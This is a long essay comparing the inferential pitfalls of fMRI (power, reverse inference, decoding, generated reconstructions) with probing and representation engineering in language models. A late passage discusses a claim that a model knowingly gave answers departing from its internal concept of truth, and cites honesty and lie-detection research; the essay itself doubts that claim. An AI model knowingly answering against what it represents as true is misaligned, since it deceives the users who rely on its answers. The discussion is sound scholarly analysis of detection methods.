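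A related distortion affects small studies even when nobody averages over selected voxels. *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* repeatedly drew samples of 30 people from a large data set. These samples showed fewer significant voxels than the full data set, but much stronger effects in those voxels. A few intense patches on a map may therefore mean only that the study was too small to detect a weaker effect spread across much of the brain. This adds to the bias towards localisation that Hardcastle and Stewart describe.

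### How many people, and for how long

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used three data sets totalling about 50,000 people to measure how strongly brain features correlate with psychological and demographic measures. They looked at brain structure and at connectivity, meaning how closely the signals in two regions rise and fall together at rest. In their strictest analysis, of 3,928 children, the median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.01. The strongest correlation that replicated in a second sample was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation between people. Activation during tasks gave correlations of similar size.

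With 25 people, close to the median sample size for imaging studies, chance could move such a correlation up or down by as much as 0.52. Two laboratories could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. In samples of fewer than 500 people, about 5% of significant results replicated.

Measurement error explains only part of why the correlation is weak. The reliability was 0.48 for connectivity in the children and 0.90 for the test of cognitive ability. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.16 for attenuation, by dividing it by √(0.48 × 0.90), gives about 0.24, which is still small.

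Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, replied that models combining signals from many regions can replicate without thousands of people. Marek and colleagues' data partly support this, since their best combined model's predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with scores in new people. But across all their combined models, the average correlation fell from 0.46 in the original sample to 0.17 in new people. The reply is most convincing for traits that the brain data predict fairly well, if researchers report accuracy in people the model has not seen. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, identify study design as another way to improve replication.

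Another option is to scan each person for longer. If random error averages out, a scan k times as long should have a reliability of

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of the short scan. In Marek and colleagues' data, six-minute scans had a reliability of 0.39. The formula predicts 0.86 for an hour, and a different project that scanned people for an hour achieved 0.79. Raising reliability from 0.39 to 0.79 would roughly halve the number of people needed to detect a given relationship, but the study would use about five times as much scanner time in total. With 20-minute scans, the predicted reliability is 0.68. The study would need about 43% fewer people and would use nearly twice the scanner time.

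Longer scans are most useful when participants are hard to find, as with a rare disease. They cannot strengthen a weak relationship or remove errors that repeat, such as those from breathing.

Not every imaging study needs thousands of people. Marek and colleagues found that 25 people are enough to map how a group's brains are typically organised, and repeated scans of one person can give a precise map of that person's brain. Studies that intervene, for example by giving a treatment, also tend to produce larger effects than studies that compare people as they are.

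### What better practice can and cannot fix

Researchers can avoid several of these errors by correcting for the number of tests, using permutation tests for clusters, measuring effects in fresh data and recruiting enough people for the question. They can also publish the full map without a threshold, so that others can check whether an area left blank in the thresholded map showed no effect or fell just below the threshold.

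Other choices depend on what the map is for. A surgeon planning to remove tissue may prefer a lenient threshold, because missing an area needed for speech could be worse than marking one that is not. A psychologist claiming to have found a new region for calculation should want a strict threshold. Both can use statistics to work out how often a threshold will mislead them, but not to decide which kind of mistake matters more, how wide an effect to expect, or which comparison task isolates calculation.

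Farah defended imaging in 2014 by separating criticisms of particular studies from criticisms of the whole method. In a passage quoted by Neuroskeptic, she accepts that uncorrected tests and circular analyses are serious problems, but says they affect a substantial minority of published research rather than most of it. She thinks broader complaints, such as that the scanner measures blood or that brain images are statistical, contain some truth but give no reason to abandon imaging or drastically reduce its use. Neuroskeptic adds that people often cite the salmon study as evidence against fMRI in general, although it was only an argument for correcting the statistics.

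Farah is right that the dead fish result doesn't discredit a properly corrected map. Her estimate of how much research is sound looks too generous for studies that link brain measures to personality or ability, since most were far too small by Marek and colleagues' standard. Her two categories also overlap, because the complaint that fMRI measures blood is too sweeping as an objection to every study but specific and serious when a researcher takes a fall in the signal to mean that a region used less oxygen.

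## Whether a mental process can be inferred from brain activity

The researchers who scanned undecided voters and reported mixed emotions about Hillary Clinton reasoned backwards, from active regions to feelings. Stricter statistics would not have helped them, because this step comes after the map is finished. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), described an "epidemic" of such reasoning in fMRI papers. It has this form:

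1. In this study, region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people were presumably using mental process X.
3. Therefore people use process X during task A.

Reverse inference means inferring a mental process from brain activity. One of Poldrack's examples is a PET study in which people could punish partners who had cheated them in an economic exchange. Effective punishment activated the dorsal striatum, a deep brain structure associated with reward, so the researchers concluded that such punishment is rewarding.

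### What activation in Broca's area reveals about language

The conclusion does not follow logically, since the striatum may respond to other things besides reward. It would follow only if region Z were active when, and only when, people used process X. A reverse inference can still provide some evidence, and Poldrack used Bayes' rule to calculate how much:

P(X | active) = P(active | X) × P(X) ÷ [P(active | X) × P(X) + P(active | not X) × P(not X)]

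P(X) is the prior probability that people use process X in this task, judged before looking at the scan. P(X | active) is the probability that they use it, judged after finding the region active.

Poldrack applied the rule to Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, which many researchers take as a sign of language. A database called BrainMap then held 3,222 comparisons between tasks from published studies. Poldrack counted how many of them reported activation inside a 20-millimetre cube in this area:

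| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share active | 19.1% | 8.5% |

If language and no language seemed equally likely beforehand, activation changes the probability of language to

0.191 × 0.5 ÷ (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) = 0.69

The ratio between the two shares, about 2.3, is the Bayes factor. It multiplies the prior odds, whatever they are. By a common convention, a factor below 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. A factor of 2.3 raises a prior of 10% only to 20%. Low priors are typical, because researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes that their task did not directly manipulate. Finding the region inactive is even less informative, lowering a 50% prior only to 47%, because most language comparisons did not activate the region either.

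The factor depends on the size of the region, falling from 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube to 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube. Part of Broca's area is about as large as a 28-millimetre cube, so an inference from "activation in Broca's area" is usually weak. The counts also reflect what researchers chose to study and publish, and Poldrack left open how much this distorts them.

An experimenter cannot make a brain region more selective but can look for other evidence that raises the prior. For example, Joshua Greene and colleagues inferred from scans that some moral dilemmas engage emotion. They also found that people took longer to approve of pushing someone off a bridge to save several others than to reject it, which suggests an emotional conflict. The scans then add evidence for a conclusion that was already fairly likely.

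### Comparing two hypotheses, one task or a whole network

Selectivity matters in Poldrack's analysis because the alternative to language is everything else a person might be doing. Machery argued in 2014 that researchers should instead compare two specific hypotheses. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, note that this also avoids having to choose a prior. The relevant quantity is then

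P(active | process X) ÷ P(active | process Y)

Suppose two theories disagree about whether people solve a puzzle by talking themselves through it or by picturing it. If talking activates the region in 19.1% of comparisons and picturing does so in only 2%, activation is nearly 10 times as likely under the first theory, even though many other processes also activate the region. This is a good way to use imaging when there are two well-defined theories, as in Coltheart's challenge. But if people solve the puzzle by some third process, the scan may strongly favour one wrong theory over another.

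Florian Hutzler defended reverse inference by restricting it to a single task. Poldrack's prior already depends on the task, and Hutzler makes the probabilities of activation depend on it too. If people are reading words, it hardly matters that music or hand movements might activate the same region. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) accepted the analysis but replied that researchers rarely use reverse inference this way. They mostly use it in tasks where they do not know what to expect. Hutzler's version works best when many earlier studies have used the same task and established which processes it involves, but that is also when researchers need it least.

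Poldrack also objected to the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which had begun to appear in peer reviews. He had written in the 2006 paper that the reasoning is deductively invalid but could help researchers discover mechanisms.

Glymour and Hanson, like Klein before them, criticise inferring mental processes from one region at a time, and propose using whole networks. A network can be more informative than any of its parts. If three regions each had a Bayes factor of 2.3 and responded independently, finding all three active would give a factor of 2.3³, or about 12. But regions in a network tend to become active together, so the second and third add less evidence than they would if they were independent. Michael Anderson, who has catalogued the many functions of single regions, suspects that networks also serve several functions. Machery considers that speculative and wants more evidence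 before giving up on networks.

### Whether the cingulate cortex signals pain

In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger concluded that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, "is selective for pain". This was an unusually bold reverse inference. Researchers had linked the region to pain, but also to resolving conflicts between responses, to planning and control, and to salience, meaning how strongly something attracts attention. Calzavarini and Cevolani use the dispute that followed the 2015 claim as their main case.

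The evidence came entirely from NeuroSynth, a program that Yarkoni and colleagues had created to combine published imaging results automatically. It extracts the brain coordinates that each paper reports and the terms that appear in the paper at least once per thousand words. For each voxel and term, it compares how often papers with and without the term report activation at that voxel. It then uses Bayes' rule, with a default prior of 50% for every term, to calculate the probability that a paper uses the term given that it reports activation there.

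Lieberman and Eisenberger compared terms for the four processes at eight points in the region. Activation there reliably accompanied all four processes, but when they inferred the process from the activation, the statistics were strongest for pain. Pain also ranked above each of the more than 3,000 other terms in the database.

Yarkoni rejected the conclusion, partly because Lieberman and Eisenberger had ranked the terms by z-score, which measures the strength of the evidence for an association, not the strength of the association itself. As with region B in the earlier example, a weak association can have a high z-score if there are enough studies. A term that many papers use may therefore outrank a rarer term that is more closely linked to the region.

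Yarkoni also objected to the equal priors. Pain appears in about 3.5% of the studies and memory in about 16%. Suppose, with invented Bayes factors, that activation at some voxel favours pain by 3 and memory by 1.5:

| Process | Bayes factor | Probability with a 50% prior | Probability with the database's frequency as prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 3 | 75% | 10% |
| Memory | 1.5 | 60% | 22% |

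The activation is better evidence for pain than for memory, yet memory is the more probable explanation. Using the database's frequencies does not fully solve the problem, because they reflect what scientists like to study rather than how often people remember things or feel pain. Yarkoni said that activation in this region reveals "almost nothing" about pain in a particular study.

Tor Wager and colleagues published a critical commentary in 2016, and Lieberman and colleagues replied by defending posterior probabilities "with fair priors". If fair priors are equal priors, these probabilities rank processes in the same order as Bayes factors do. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which process the activation favours, but it cannot establish which process a person was probably using. Calzavarini and Cevolani point out that neuroscientists use both posterior probabilities and Bayes factors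 without discussing the difference. They consider Yarkoni's pessimism premature, since nobody has yet worked out how to compare competing reverse inferences properly.

Even if researchers agreed on a measure, they would still have to establish what the terms stand for. Painful stimuli are nearly always salient, so a region that responded only to salience would still be active in most studies of pain. If the salient stimuli in other studies were milder, "pain" could be the best label for the region even though it does not respond to pain specifically. Scientists may also describe control or conflict in several ways, which would spread the evidence for one process over several terms. The analysis therefore supports a link between the region and studies of pain, but not the claim that activity there is a sign of pain in particular.

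Wager thinks NeuroSynth is better suited to suggesting hypotheses than to justifying conclusions. Calzavarini and Cevolani call this use weak reverse inference and give an example in which it helped. Wolfgang Pauli and colleagues used NeuroSynth to study the striatum and found that part of it was associated with working memory and arithmetic. Earlier researchers had mostly linked those abilities to the cortex and may not have looked for them in the striatum. An association like this can justify a new experiment even if it is far too weak to show what anyone was thinking.

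### Forward inference and the list of mental processes

Neuroscientists generally have more confidence in forward inference than in reverse inference. Forward inference starts with a mental process that a task is thought to engage and identifies the brain regions that serve it. (Henson uses the term more narrowly, for choosing between theories by comparing patterns of activity.) In the 2025 talk mentioned earlier, Roskies challenged this confidence in forward inference. According to UC Irvine, which hosted the talk, Roskies also argued that scientists criticise reverse inference too much, and that both kinds of inference are closely tied to the problem of cognitive ontology. A cognitive ontology lists the mental processes that exist and describes how they are related.

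There is a good case for being more cautious about forward inference than about reverse inference. A reverse inference can succeed if a region's activity merely tends to accompany a process. A forward inference usually ends with a claim about what the region does, which is much harder to support. The researcher has to assume that the task engages the process, that the comparison task does not, and that adding the process leaves everything else unchanged (pure insertion). Reverse inference also depends on these assumptions, because every count in Poldrack's table relies on someone's decision about whether a comparison involved language. If those decisions are wrong, both kinds of inference fail.

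The categories can also be wrong even when researchers apply them consistently. BrainMap divided language into written form, sound, meaning, speech and syntax, and memory into explicit, implicit and working memory. Poldrack doubted that such coarse categories match the organisation of the mind. Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, gives a hypothetical case in which Broca's area processes information that comes in sequences, whether or not it is linguistic. Suppose that

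- sequences are involved in 40% of language comparisons and 10% of others, and
- the region is active in 40% of comparisons that involve sequences and 5% of those that do not.

The region would then be active in 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5%, or 19%, of language comparisons and 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5%, or 8.5%, of the others. These are the shares Poldrack found. A region with a Bayes factor of 8 for sequences would look like one with a factor of 2.3 for language. Low selectivity may therefore mean that the region does many things, or that researchers are sorting the tasks by the wrong property.

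Poldrack proposed that scientists build a detailed shared list of mental processes, as geneticists did for the functions of genes, and later worked on one called the Cognitive Atlas. Others have tried to revise the list by starting with a brain region and looking at which tasks activate it. Sarah Genon and colleagues divided part of the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movement, into five subregions. One was active in tasks involving long-term memory, imagined scenes and deception. They suggested that this subregion contributes something these tasks have in common, which they later described as processing sequences.

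If researchers define a process as whatever activates a region, however, the region will be selective by definition, much as in Page's objection about high and low tones. A broad label also makes it easier to call a region selective. "Task engagement maintenance", which some researchers have proposed as the function of the anterior insula, could apply to almost anything a person does in a scanner. A new category is useful only if it predicts something that researchers did not use to create it. Genon's suggestion, for example, implies that a new task should activate the subregion if it involves sequences, and less so if the same items come in no particular order.

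### How a classifier learns to decode brain activity

Decoding uses more of the data than a count of active regions does. It means predicting a stimulus, task or mental state from a pattern across many voxels, using a trained statistical model called a classifier. Weiskopf describes the usual procedure:

1. Participants do two or more tasks, or see two or more kinds of stimulus, in the scanner.
2. The researchers turn each reading into a list of numbers, one per voxel, and label it with the task or stimulus.
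3. They set aside some of the data, often all the data from one participant.
4. The classifier learns from the remaining data how much weight to give each voxel.
5. The researchers fix the weights and count how often the classifier correctly labels the data they set aside.

A linear classifier calculates a score from the voxel values x₁, x₂ and so on:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The classifier assigns one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose stripes tilted to the left raise the signal by 0.6% in one voxel and 0.4% in another, and stripes tilted to the right do the reverse. The average is 0.5% in both cases, so an analysis of the average would find no difference. With weights of 1 and −1 and b = 0, the scores are +0.2 and −0.2, so the classifier can distinguish the two tilts. A common type of classifier, the support vector machine, uses the boundary that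 is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

In 2005 Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong trained a classifier on visual cortex activity from people looking at stripes tilted one way or the other. They then showed both sets of stripes at once and asked people to attend to one set. The classifier identified the attended set with nearly 80% accuracy. The picture was the same in both conditions, so this is fairly good evidence that the activity pattern depended on attention.

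A classifier's accuracy can be converted into a Bayes factor, the measure used for Broca's area. Wager and colleagues reported in 2013 that a classifier distinguished painful from merely warm stimuli with 93% sensitivity and specificity. The factor is 93 ÷ 7, or about 13, which counts as strong evidence. Chun Siong Soon and colleagues predicted with 59% accuracy whether people would choose to add or subtract, using scans from four seconds before the people were aware of deciding. If errors were equally common in both directions, the factor is 59 ÷ 41, or 1.4, which is weaker than Poldrack's figure for Broca's area. The predictions were better than chance but reveal very little about any one decision.

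These factors apply only to the alternatives in the experiment. A pattern that separates pain from warmth might also appear when people feel itchy or disgusted. *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* observed in 2017 that most decoders are highly accurate in a narrow setting, but that there is little evidence they work at other sites, with other experimental designs or in other populations. Decoding therefore has a version of the problem that Poldrack found in Hutzler's defence.

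### From "can be decoded" to "the brain represents it"

Soon and colleagues concluded that the regions whose activity they decoded "encode freely chosen abstract intentions". Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call the assumption behind such conclusions the decoder's dictum. It holds that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie and colleagues argue that the dictum is false but think a better version is possible.

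Researchers can decode information from a brain area even if the rest of the brain cannot access it or does not use it. Weiskopf gives the example of primary visual cortex, the first area of cortex to receive input from the eyes. Classifiers can use its activity to distinguish complex objects, but there is little reason to think that this area computes what kind of object a person is seeing. Different objects have different edges, and a classifier can learn which edges go with which object. In principle, researchers could decode the same information from the retina.

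Decoding can also succeed when the brain uses a different format from the one the researchers have in mind, so success does not by itself show that the brain uses that format. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulated brain that represented numbers in binary. The researchers could still decode the numbers using features of decimal numbers, because the two systems correspond in a regular way.

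A classifier's failure to decode information from voxels also does not prove that the information is absent from the brain. Recordings from single neurons in macaque visual cortex can reveal which face the animal is seeing, but classifiers working on voxels could not recover this. Weiskopf suggests that neurons with similar preferences are not close enough together, so their responses average out within a voxel.

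Del Pinal and Nathan are more optimistic. In *Two Kinds of Reverse Inference in Cognitive Neuroscience*, they distinguish inferences based on patterns of activity from the older kind based on location. According to Weiskopf, their main argument is that a classifier learns the link between pattern and process within the experiment itself. Researchers do not have to assume that the process has its own region, or rely on studies of other tasks for the region's supposed function.

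Weiskopf replies that this does not establish what researchers usually want to know, which is whether the brain activity carries out the mental process. He calls this functional reverse inference and distinguishes it from predictive reverse inference, which requires only that the activity be a reliable sign of the process. For example, a pattern might reliably indicate that someone is lying, and be useful in court, without being part of how the brain produces the lie. He gives three reasons why decoding is better suited to predictive inference than to functional inference.

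A classifier can use any information that helps it tell tasks apart, even if that information is unrelated to the mental process being studied. If two tasks require different button presses, for example, a classifier can distinguish them by activity in the motor cortex, even if the researcher is interested in memory. Weiskopf's *What Decoding Can't Do* mentions a study that decoded reinforcement, meaning the processing of rewards and punishments, from 30% of all voxels. So much of the brain probably isn't specialised for this. Researchers can leave the motor cortex out of the analysis, but they cannot remove irrelevant information from the region they want to study.

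The weights are also a poor guide to where the information is. Suppose region 1 records a signal s from the task plus twice the effect of breathing, n, while region 2 records only breathing:

region 1 = s + 2n

region 2 = n

region 1 − 2 × region 2 = s

The best classifier gives region 2 twice as much weight as region 1, with the opposite sign, although region 2 contains no information about the task and only serves to cancel the noise. A coloured map of the weights would draw attention to the wrong region. The weights can also change from one run to the next. In one study that Weiskopf cites, the settings that raised accuracy from 50% to about 72% reduced the correlation between repeated weight maps from 0.5 to zero. *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging* presents decoding as a route to principled reverse inference, but also notes that decoding tests a model as a whole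 and does not show which of its variables matter.

Finally, a classifier does not distinguish causes from effects. It works equally well whether the brain activity produces the mental state, results from it, or shares a cause with it.

If a pattern reliably accompanies recollection, and that link still holds in a new task, finding the pattern there is evidence that people are recollecting, whatever role it plays in the brain. Prediction of this kind is enough for many purposes, including Coltheart's. But a link that depended on button presses will fail when people answer aloud, and researchers cannot detect this from accuracy in the original experiment. To judge when the link will fail, they need to know why the pattern accompanies the process.

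Further experiments can narrow the gap between decoding brain activity and inferring a mental process. Researchers can test the classifier with new stimuli and a different way of responding, as Kamitani and Tong partly did. They can also check whether people make mistakes on trials where the pattern is unclear, which would suggest that the brain relies on the information the classifier uses. The strongest test is to disrupt the activity and see whether the ability suffers, which provides the kind of evidence from outside imaging that Henson also wanted.

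### Pictures and descriptions reconstructed from scans

Some decoders produce pictures or video instead of labels, and the results can look like recordings of what a person saw. *NEURONS++* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system that produces both. The system first converts voxel values into the kind of numerical summary that CLIP, an existing image model, produces for pictures. From this summary it works out the outlines of the main objects, what they are, a verbal description of the scene and a blurry version of the picture. A diffusion model, which has learned from a very large number of images how pictures usually look, then produces a sharp image or a short clip.

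The scan does not contain enough detail for a sharp picture, so the diffusion model has to add a great deal. If the earlier stages indicate a dog on a beach, the model can add fur, waves and shadows that look right but are not based on the person's brain activity. Suppose a decoder could identify only which of 50 kinds of scene someone saw. It would provide log₂ 50, or less than six, bits of information, yet the finished picture might have hundreds of thousands of pixels and closely resemble the original. Decoding text has the same problem, since a language model can turn a few correctly decoded words into a convincing sentence.

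Wang and colleagues accept that a plausible picture may reflect the generative model more than the brain. They stress that this matters most when nobody can check the answer, such as when a person is imagining something or a paralysed patient is trying to communicate. They tested their system by altering the scans in small steps, removing data from some regions and amplifying data from others. They report that the pictures changed in the expected direction, that the system was sensitive to the parts of the cortex relevant to the stimulus, and that amplifying a region's data changed what the picture showed.

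These tests are evidence that the output depends on the scan. They do not measure how much of a picture's detail depends on it, because the output of a system that decoded only the kind of scene would also change when its input changed. A more demanding test would compare the reconstructions with pictures that the diffusion model makes from a correct label, such as "dog on a beach", and no brain data. Another would check whether a reconstruction matches the picture the person saw better than it matches other pictures of dogs on beaches. Only what the reconstruction gets right beyond the label can count as additional information from the brain.

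### What more interpretable patterns would mean

A generative model can also supply the scans. In *BrainExplore*, Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues (2025) looked for the visual concepts that the cortex represents, without choosing the concepts in advance. They used scans of eight people who had each looked at about 10,000 photographs. For each region of each person's visual cortex, they found a set of patterns whose weighted sums approximated the responses. One method was independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for patterns that vary independently. Another was a sparse autoencoder, a model that learns a large set of patterns but uses only a few to rebuild each response. Researchers more often apply sparse autoencoders to artificial neural networks.

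Software then found the photographs most strongly associated with each pattern, and language models generated candidate descriptions of what those photographs had in common. This produced a list of about 1,300 concepts, such as "open mouth" or "surfing". Each pattern's score for a concept was the share of its top photographs that contained the concept, adjusted for rare concepts. Wasserman and colleagues counted a concept as interpretable if at least one pattern scored above 0.5 for it.

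With the measured scans alone, the two methods together found an average of 105 interpretable concepts per person. The number rose to 250 when Wasserman and colleagues added about 120,000 predicted scans. A model trained to predict brain responses from images generated these scans for photographs that nobody had viewed in the scanner.

Predicted scans entered the procedure twice, once in learning the patterns and again in scoring them. A further analysis in the paper makes it possible to separate the two effects, by scoring the same patterns with and without predicted scans:

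| Share of concepts scoring above 0.5 | Learned and scored on measured scans | Learned on both, scored on measured scans | Learned and scored on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 0.9% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 7.9% | 8.2% | 17.4% |
| Both methods | 7.9% | 9.8% | 21.5% |

The first column is an average over eight people and the others may not cover the same group, so the comparison is approximate. For ICA, learning from predicted scans produced a large increase even when only measured scans counted towards the score, so the patterns had become better at sorting responses from actual brains. For the sparse autoencoders and for the two methods combined, most of the increase appeared only when the same patterns were scored on predicted scans as well.

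Either of two explanations would account for that increase in the number of interpretable concepts. A single measured scan is noisy, so some of a pattern's top photographs are there by chance. A predicted scan has no such noise and may reveal a concept that the noise obscured. Alternatively, the concept may come from the photographs, because a predicted scan is calculated entirely from an image. If the prediction model uses visual features that separate surfing from tennis, its output can separate them too, whether or not the person's cortex does.

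Wasserman and colleagues say they verified every interpretation on measured scans. But the score averages the results for measured and predicted scans, so a concept with 0.3 on the measured scans and 0.8 on the predicted ones would pass with 0.55. Reporting each concept's measured score separately would show how many depend on the predictions. As a control, the researchers could train the prediction model on scans paired with the wrong photographs and repeat the whole procedure. Any concepts that still passed would have come from the images and the software.

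Agreement between people provides some independent support, but it varies by region. In an area that responds to bodies, pairs of people shared 84% of their interpretable concepts, significantly more than when the researchers assigned regions to people at random. In seven of the nine regions tested, pairs did not share significantly more than with random assignment. When the researchers compared all eight people together, this was true of only three regions. In regions without a significant difference, people may have shared concepts because the same concepts appeared throughout the visual cortex. Predicted scans could also make people look more alike than they are, because the same type of model produced everyone's scans.

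Wasserman and colleagues agree that only targeted experiments can confirm the new concepts. For a pattern labelled "surfing", researchers could show new participants photographs of surfers, of swimmers in the same waves and of empty surfboards, and measure their brain responses directly. If the photographs of swimmers produced the pattern just as strongly, the label would be wrong, even if many predicted scans had supported it.

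## Whether an artificial neural network's states are observed or inferred

One reason to doubt the "surfing" pattern was that a single brain scan is noisy. An artificial neural network has no such noise because it is a calculation on a computer. Anyone with a copy can print every number in it, then run the same input again and get the same numbers.

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and, in many networks, replaces a negative total with zero. The number it then outputs is its activation. If it receives 2 and 0.4 and its weights are 0.5 and −1, its activation is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.4, or 0.6. Training sets the weights by repeatedly changing them slightly in whatever direction reduces the network's errors.

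A large language model is a network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Each layer produces a vector, or list of activations, for every token in the text so far. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the example "New Orleans is in". The layers move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model predicts the next token only from the last layer's vector for "in". That vector must therefore contain whatever the model needs to rate "Louisiana" as likely and "banana" as unlikely. It consists of thousands of unlabeled numbers.

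### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the text from the activations alone. Suppose a vector has two activations, (3, 1) after a plural noun and (1, 3) after a singular one. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gets 2 for plural and −2 for singular. Decoding does the same with voxels, and in both cases success shows only that the information is present.

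A sparse autoencoder, which Wasserman and colleagues used on brain scans, is trained without labels. It rewrites each vector as a combination of a few learned features. For example, if it has learned the features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), it can rewrite the vector (2, 0.5, 2) as 2 times the first plus 0.5 times the second. A researcher then reads the texts in which the first feature is strongest and, if most of them mention Paris, names it "Paris". Researchers use this method because single units often have no clear meaning. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that many suspect networks spread each feature over many units.

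In a causal intervention, the researcher changes an activation, lets the model finish its calculation and watches the output. In the probe example, the direction v = (1, −1) separates plural from singular. To remove that direction from a vector R, the researcher calculates

R′ = R − (R · v ÷ |v|²) v

This turns both (3, 1) and (1, 3) into (2, 2), so the probe can no longer tell them apart. After the word "People", a model normally rates "are" as more likely than "is". If it now rates them about equally, it was probably using the information the researcher removed. The researcher can also replace (3, 1) with (1, 3) and see whether the model switches to "is".

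### A scan for language models

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) explicitly modeled an early method for reading a network's activations on brain imaging. They called it Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT). A "LAT scan" has three steps, like a neuroimaging study: design a stimulus and task, collect the activations, and fit a linear model. To find a direction for a process such as honesty, they pair a prompt that calls for the process with a reference prompt that does not, subtract one set of activations from the other, and find the direction in which the differences vary most.

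This is the subtraction method again, and it relies on an assumption much like pure insertion. If the two prompts also differ in tone or length, the direction may reflect that difference instead.

Zou and colleagues applied LAT to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The largest model they tested scored 29.9% when they took the answer it rated most likely, but 66 to 70% when they took the answer LAT rated most truthful. They concluded that the model often knowingly gave answers that departed from its internal concept of truth. But the same model scored 59.2% when it was simply asked how truthful each answer was, so about three quarters of the improvement required no access to activations. In the smallest model, asking raised the score only from 31% to 32%, while LAT raised it to 55 to 59%, so the activations contained information that was missing from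 the model's replies. These results don't establish that the model knowingly ignored that information, since a model trained on human writing may rate a misconception as likely just because people often repeat it.

Zou and colleagues accept that reading a direction shows only a correlation. To show that the direction has an effect, they recommend strengthening or weakening it. Removing the direction tests whether the network needs it, much as studies of brain damage test whether a brain region is needed. Removing everything related to the concept and then restoring only that direction tests whether the direction is enough.

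### The two chains, link by link

| Inference | Brain imaging | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| From the instrument to the recorded quantity | Movement and uneven fields alter the protons' signal | The computer copies each activation exactly |
| From the recorded quantity to the units' activity | Depends on blood flow, oxygen use and neurovascular coupling | No inference, because the activation is the unit's activity |
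| From the units' activity to a summary | Each voxel averages many neurons, and analysts choose the smoothing and threshold | Researchers choose the layer, the token and the kind of probe or autoencoder |
| From the summary to what the system uses | Requires brain damage, stimulation or drugs | Researchers can change any activation and run the model again |
| From what the system uses to a mental process or meaning | Depends on the tasks and on a list of mental processes | Depends on the test sentences, their labels and a definition of belief or planning |

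The first two rows cover most of what physiologists dispute about the BOLD signal, and they pose no problem for networks when the researcher has the model. An outsider who sees only a model's replies has no activations to examine. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats what a probe can read as depending on the auditor's level of access.

The third row still involves assumptions. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists several common ones: that a concept corresponds to a direction, that the direction stays the same throughout a text and across contexts, and that it lies in a single layer. If these are wrong, a probe may miss a concept that the network does represent, just as a classifier working on voxels can fail to identify which face a monkey is seeing.

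### The case that access removes the main difficulties

Herrmann and Levinstein say that researchers have "perfect low-level access" to language models. Researchers can change any weight or activation. They can also reset the model so that every test starts from the same state, whereas a psychologist can't erase a participant's memory of the first scan before running the second.

Direct access to a network's activations resolves some of the problems raised in the debates about brain imaging. Klein worried that a large change in a region might be a by-product of processing elsewhere. In a network, a researcher can cancel the change and see whether the output stays the same. Roskies listed several kinds of neural activity that could produce the same rise in signal, but an activation is not ambiguous in this way. Researchers can also test a network on a million sentences, so they don't have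 to rely on small samples.

Defenders of this view also think that the last inference is achievable. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) reject the sceptical argument that a language model cannot track what is true because it only predicts the next word. They say sceptics confuse a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet people track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that being trained to predict words does not prevent a model from representing the world.

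There is also some direct evidence. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, cites a network trained on the board game Othello that keeps an internal record of the board. It also reports that larger language models answer related questions more consistently, as one would expect if they held stable beliefs. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The readings predicted whether a model would later retract a wrong answer, although the probes weren't trained to predict this. That is a good sign, but it doesn't establish that the probes measure belief, since a state that tracked only how familiar an answer was might also predict retraction.

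### A microprocessor examined with neuroscientists' methods

Critics reply that the hard inference was always from an internal state to what it represents. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state, from its content, which is what the state is about. Researchers use the word "feature" for both, which makes it easy to overlook that they have exact access only to the vehicles.

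Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how far complete access to a system's states helps researchers understand it. An earlier thought experiment, *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had imagined a neuropsychologist who collects computers damaged by hammer blows and discovers that the video card is necessary for video. Jonas and Kording ran actual experiments on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip's circuits and built the simulation, which gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated the starting up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviour, and analysed the recordings as they would recordings from a brain.

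| Method | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
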